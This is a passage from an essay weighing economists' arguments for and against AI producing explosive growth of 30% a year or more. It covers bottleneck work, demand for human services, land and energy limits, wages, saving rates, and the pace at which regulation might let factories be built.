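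Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) is more confident in its reply, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that robots should match a typical person at general physical labor by about 2030, which would leave things like energy as the remaining weak links. But this forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones. Progress in programming is weak evidence about when machines could rewire a renovated building or care for a patient with dementia through a confused night, which are two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might stay human for decades.

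### Human work that doesn't hold back growth

Some human work may survive without limiting economic growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality, can stay at the same level while everything else grows.

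Restrepo proves that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, assuming that AI can do every task with a finite amount of computing power and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Suppose AI could do a certain kind of engineer's work for $1,000 an hour, while a human engineer charges $100. At first nobody would use the AI. But as the economy grows and engineers become scarcer relative to everything else, their hourly rate rises. When it reaches $1,000, firms start using AI, and the supply of engineering can expand again. People may keep doing supplementary work forever, but only because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

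Once this has happened, output grows as fast as computing power does. If AI also does research, output grows faster still. With the returns to research that Bloom and his colleagues estimated, computing power would have to grow by about 23% a year for output to grow by 30%. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given and does not examine whether the economy could pay for it. His proof also concerns the long run, so it doesn't rule out decades of slow growth first. Restrepo gives a reason to doubt that any remaining human job must become a bottleneck, but he doesn't show that machines will be able to do every task.

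### Services that people want from people

Sometimes customers want a human even when a machine can do the job. Sports fans watch athletes partly because the athletes are human, and some patients would rather talk to a human therapist. Restrepo replies that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it wasn't human. His argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for sports, where people are paying for a human performance.

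Demand of this kind could slow measured growth because of the way statisticians calculate GDP. Real GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each good and service, weighted by what people currently spend on it. Suppose the output of machine-made goods grows by 40% a year and the output of human-made services doesn't grow. If people spend 10% of their money on the services, GDP grows by 36%. If they spend half, it grows by 20%, and if they spend 90%, by only 4%. Growth falls below 30% once the services make up more than a quarter of spending, even though the output of everything else is still growing by 40%. If statisticians kept using first-year prices, they would report growth close to 40%.

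Whether spending would shift this far depends on the elasticity of substitution between human-made services and other goods. As other goods become cheaper, the services take a growing share of spending if the elasticity is below 1 and a shrinking share if it is above 1. The share shrank for hand-woven cloth. Some people still pay extra for it, but machine-made cloth took over nearly the whole market. Nobody knows how people many times richer than we are would choose, and the answer may differ between services.

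GATE, Epoch AI's model of how investment in AI would affect the economy, cannot represent such a shift because it has only one kind of consumer good, so households can't choose to spend more on human-made services. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, made the related criticism that GATE uses a constant for how far human labor and AI complement each other, although this relationship will probably change as AI improves. In his example, AI at first makes experienced workers more valuable and later replaces or supervises them. Golub was writing about production, but a constant would be just as unsuitable for modeling changes in what customers want.

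Unlike the other objections in this section, this one could be right even if machines could do everything. Barnett could answer that a job isn't fully automated if customers insist on a human. That would save his claim, but it would make full automation depend on people's tastes as well as on technology. The problem also affects his bets, since both use real gross world product, though he can also win the bet with Sanders on energy consumption.

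## Physical limits, slow investment and regulation

Even if machines could do every task and customers accepted their work, the economy would still need land, energy and materials. Someone would have to pay for the machines, and governments would have to approve the factories and power stations.

### Land, energy and falling wages

Barnett agrees that fixed factors such as land and energy will eventually slow growth. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) expects that as long as technology is far from its limits, a growing population of people and AI workers will produce ideas fast enough to outweigh any shortage of these factors, giving the economy increasing returns. Once little remains to invent, each additional worker or machine produces less because all of them must share the same land and energy. To show that invention must run out, he calculates that productivity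 growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The calculation proves that a limit exists, but not that we are near it. Erdil and Besiroglu tried to estimate how much further output could grow. Enough sunlight reaches the Earth to supply about a thousand times the energy people now use, though capturing all of it would mean covering the planet. Built-up areas take up only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could rise at least a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently. At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold rise would take about 17 and a half years. So limits on land and energy probably wouldn't prevent explosive growth from starting, though they could end it within a couple of decades.

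Erdil and Besiroglu also used history to estimate the chance that a new bottleneck would stop growth from accelerating. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold from the early farming era until slower population growth stopped the acceleration. If a bottleneck appears about once per thirtyfold acceleration, a rule based on this single case, there is a 40% chance of meeting one before growth speeds up another tenfold. They settled on a lower figure and judged it "unlikely" that fixed factors would block explosive growth.

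The same scarcity leads Barnett to expect wages to fall. In a competitive market, employers pay what one more worker would add to output. If AI workers multiply faster than the buildings and equipment they need, each additional worker adds less, so wages can fall even during explosive growth. If wages are 60% of output, a person's pay in the earlier illustrative economy with $10,000 AI workers would fall from $90,000 to about $20,000 while output grew by 39% a year.

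Barnett thinks new technology could offset this effect for many years, and wages might even rise. In the long run he expects them to fall toward the cost of running an AI worker, which may need less energy than a human doing the same work. AI workers could also make food expensive by driving up the price of land. He gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive, within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He isn't predicting that people will starve, because the economy would be producing far more than it does today and people could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

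Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, which Barnett accepts, but he points out that the work might not pay enough to buy food. A better objection is that scarce land alone may not lower wages very much. If land keeps a 5% share of income while labor and capital both grow a thousandfold, output rises about 700-fold and wages fall by only 29%, even without new technology. Wages would fall much further if land were so hard to replace that its share of income rose as it became scarcer.

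### How fast factories could build more factories

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online analysis revised in May 2026, estimates how fast an economy could expand with today's production methods if machines did all the work. It starts from US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. For example, steelmakers buy ore, coal and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel. It adds data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. It then calculates the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which all the industries together could reproduce themselves if nobody consumed anything.

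The analysis then adds the costs that would slow the expansion. Each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it, and the rates are converted to annual growth.

| What the estimate includes | Growth with factories running as they do today | Growth with factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, all output reinvested | 84% | 134% |
| Cost of robots and computers | 75% | 120% |
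| Poorer ores and more expensive energy | 67% | 101% |
| Time to deliver equipment and put up buildings | 57% | 80% |
| People consuming part of the output | 26% | 38% |

The cost of replacing workers affects growth surprisingly little. The analysis assumes a robot costs $30,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth in the second row would still be 39% or 58%.

These rates are for an economy that has already reorganized for growth. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. According to the second part of the analysis, this change would take several years.

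The allowance for energy also looks too small. According to the analysis, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Switching entirely to solar power and batteries would cut growth from 120% to 57%, and nuclear power would cut it to 65%, but in the table it falls only to 101%. If the later steps shrink in proportion, solar power lowers the final figure from 38% to about 23%. Better technology could make up the difference, since the analysis assumes none beyond what is needed to automate labor.

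*The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, because shortages and construction delays could not slow a fully automated economy that much. This seems right if slow means 2 or 3% a year, but it is less clear if it means 30%, because people might choose to consume much of what the economy produces.

### Will people save enough?

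The last row of the table assumes that people reinvest a little over half of what they produce, after replacing worn-out equipment. If they reinvested only a quarter, growth would be between 12% and 16%. Even with factories staffed around the clock, people would have to reinvest about 44% for growth to reach 30%.

Automation might lead people to save more, a possibility Jesús Fernández-Villaverde studies in *Saving for the Machines* (2026). EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports two of his simulations, which assume the same technological progress. Growth reaches 11.7% a year when households choose how much to save, but only 2.2% when saving stays at 23%, the model's figure for the United States in 2025. After 20 years, the first economy would be about nine times its original size and the second about one and a half times.

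Households save more in the first simulation mainly because automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital. The inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year bonds also rises from 5.1% to 13.6%, which makes saving more rewarding. The result supports Barnett's view that investment would respond to automation, but growth still falls well short of 30%.

In the model, people who live from paycheck to paycheck suffer losses equivalent to between two-fifths and two-thirds of their consumption. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that governments could temporarily keep these people's consumption on its previous path by spending no more than a fifth of GDP. Taxing capital to raise the money might leave less to invest, but without this support many voters would have good reason to oppose automation.

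Construction time seems to be a smaller problem. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years between investing in AI workers and using them would lower growth only slightly. They also note that China has grown by about 15% in a single year, so explosive growth would be only twice as fast as a large economy has already grown. But China was catching up with richer economies it could copy, and no automated economy exists yet to copy.

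Companies also need time to reorganize. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, note that investment in AI has surged since late 2022, while American productivity growth has stayed near its historical average. They think this is consistent with the early stages of past technologies, when firms had to train workers and rearrange production before they benefited. In their model, measured productivity falls before it rises.

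An AI that could do everything a person does might require less of this reorganization, because a company could put it straight into an existing job. But companies will probably first get AI that does only part of each job, and adapting to that could take years.

### The next 15 years

Moll and Imas (2026) combine several of these objections in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast.

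They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6%. Growth of 30% would make people about 51 times as rich. This is a useful check on people who mention 30% casually, but it is a weak argument against that figure because Barnett predicts a very large increase.

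Their main argument is that double-digit growth depends on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on automated goods, rather than on human services or things that need scarce materials.
- Companies find buyers for the extra output and invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
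- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas are too strict in requiring all five assumptions. The last one would help, but the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* don't depend on it. Barnett would find it harder to do without the first, because 15 years is a short time to develop machines for every job and then build enough of them.

Moll and Imas acknowledge that standard growth theory does not limit growth to single digits, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Their dispute with Barnett is therefore about timing, and it is smaller than it first appears. Barnett's median date for 30% growth, the mid-2040s, is outside the period they discuss, and his median date for growth above 5% is not far from their baseline. They disagree more about the chance of an early explosion, which Barnett thought likely enough to bet on.

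Moll has staked $40,000 on this view in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, his wager with MacAskill and others. He loses if growth in American output per person reaches 15% in even one quarter by the end of 2033. Only humans count toward the per-person figure, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. Moll could easily win and Barnett still be right, because the bet ends about a decade before Barnett's median date.

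### Permits and politics

Bryan Caplan thinks political obstacles will outlast any technical ones. He asks how world output could soar when companies have to wait a decade for building permits. He thinks ordinary rules could gradually hold AI back without a ban, as they have held back nuclear power for eight decades. He also doubts that AI could talk regulators into changing the rules, because there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be and regulators could ask an AI how to resist. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, which is about a different bet, Caplan compares AI to electricity and the internet and expects its full effect to take decades.

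The economist Matt Clancy made a broader version of this argument in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu estimated a 65% chance of explosive growth lasting at least a decade if AI could do most or all human tasks, while Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20%.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". New drugs need clinical trials, buildings need planning permission, plumbers and lawyers need licenses, and crops take time to grow. Some AI work would also be wasted, for example when rival advertisers use it to cancel out each other's efforts. He doesn't think any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks together they probably would. Industries without such obstacles might grow very fast, but their products would become cheap and make up a small share of GDP, which is the Baumol effect again.

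Besiroglu replied that many delays could shrink if AI put a thousand times more effort into research. Engineers could test many rockets at once instead of waiting for each one to fail, and simulations could replace some experiments. He also argued that a scarce material would limit growth only if the economy needed it, had no substitute for it, and couldn't increase its supply perhaps tenfold.

On regulation, Besiroglu pointed out that the cost of training an AI model was falling by about 60% a year. Within ten years, he argued, hobbyists would be able to train models that only the largest companies could afford to train in 2023, and governments would need extraordinary surveillance to stop them. He also expected the enormous gains from AI to create pressure to remove restrictions. Clancy found much of this speculative. He noted that the political argument depends on AI being very powerful,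 so it fails if other bottlenecks make AI less powerful than Besiroglu expects.

In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu judged regulation "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They think AI will be more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because it offers military advantages as well as economic ones. Countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons, but they have still spread. They also describe how England tried to keep the machines of the industrial revolution to itself by banning their export and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. Smugglers got machines and blueprints out anyway, and England repealed the bans by the 1840s.

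These examples show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad. Caplan is worried about rules on what people may build in their own country, which are much easier to enforce. Cheaper training helps people evade limits on AI models but not permit requirements. Explosive growth would require a great many steelworks, power stations and factories, which can't be hidden the way a hobbyist's computer can.

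### Would one permissive country be enough?

A reader of Caplan's post replied that other countries could outcompete those that keep their restrictions. Rivalry already affects policy to some extent. According to Business AM's *Duitsland waarschuwt* (2026), Germany rejected a pause in AI development in September 2026 to protect Europe's digital independence. But rejecting a pause is much easier than letting companies build factories wherever they like.

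Suppose one country removes its restrictions while the rest of the world keeps them and continues to grow at about 3% a year, the current world rate (Stan 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). If that country produces a quarter of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, and grows by 30% in a year, world output grows by less than 10%. For world output to grow by 30% that year, the country would have to more than double its own output.

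But its share of the world economy would rise, so its growth would add more to world growth each year. The table shows how long world growth would take to reach 30% if every other country kept growing at 3%.

| Country's initial share of world output | Years if it grows by 40% annually | Years if it grows by 60% annually |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 2 |
| 5% | 13 | 6 |
| 1% | 18 | 10 |

One large permissive economy could therefore raise world growth to 30%, but only if it grew by well over 30% a year for several years. Growth of exactly 30% there would not be enough, because slower growth elsewhere would pull the world average below 30%.

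A small country is a less plausible candidate. If it started with 1% of world output and grew by 40% a year, it would have to expand more than 400-fold on its own territory, using materials from neighbors that might refuse to sell. A large country would also depend on imports, but its success might shorten the wait by persuading others to relax their rules.

For Barnett to win his bet with Caplan in this way, a country the size of the United States would have to start growing 40% a year by about 2035.
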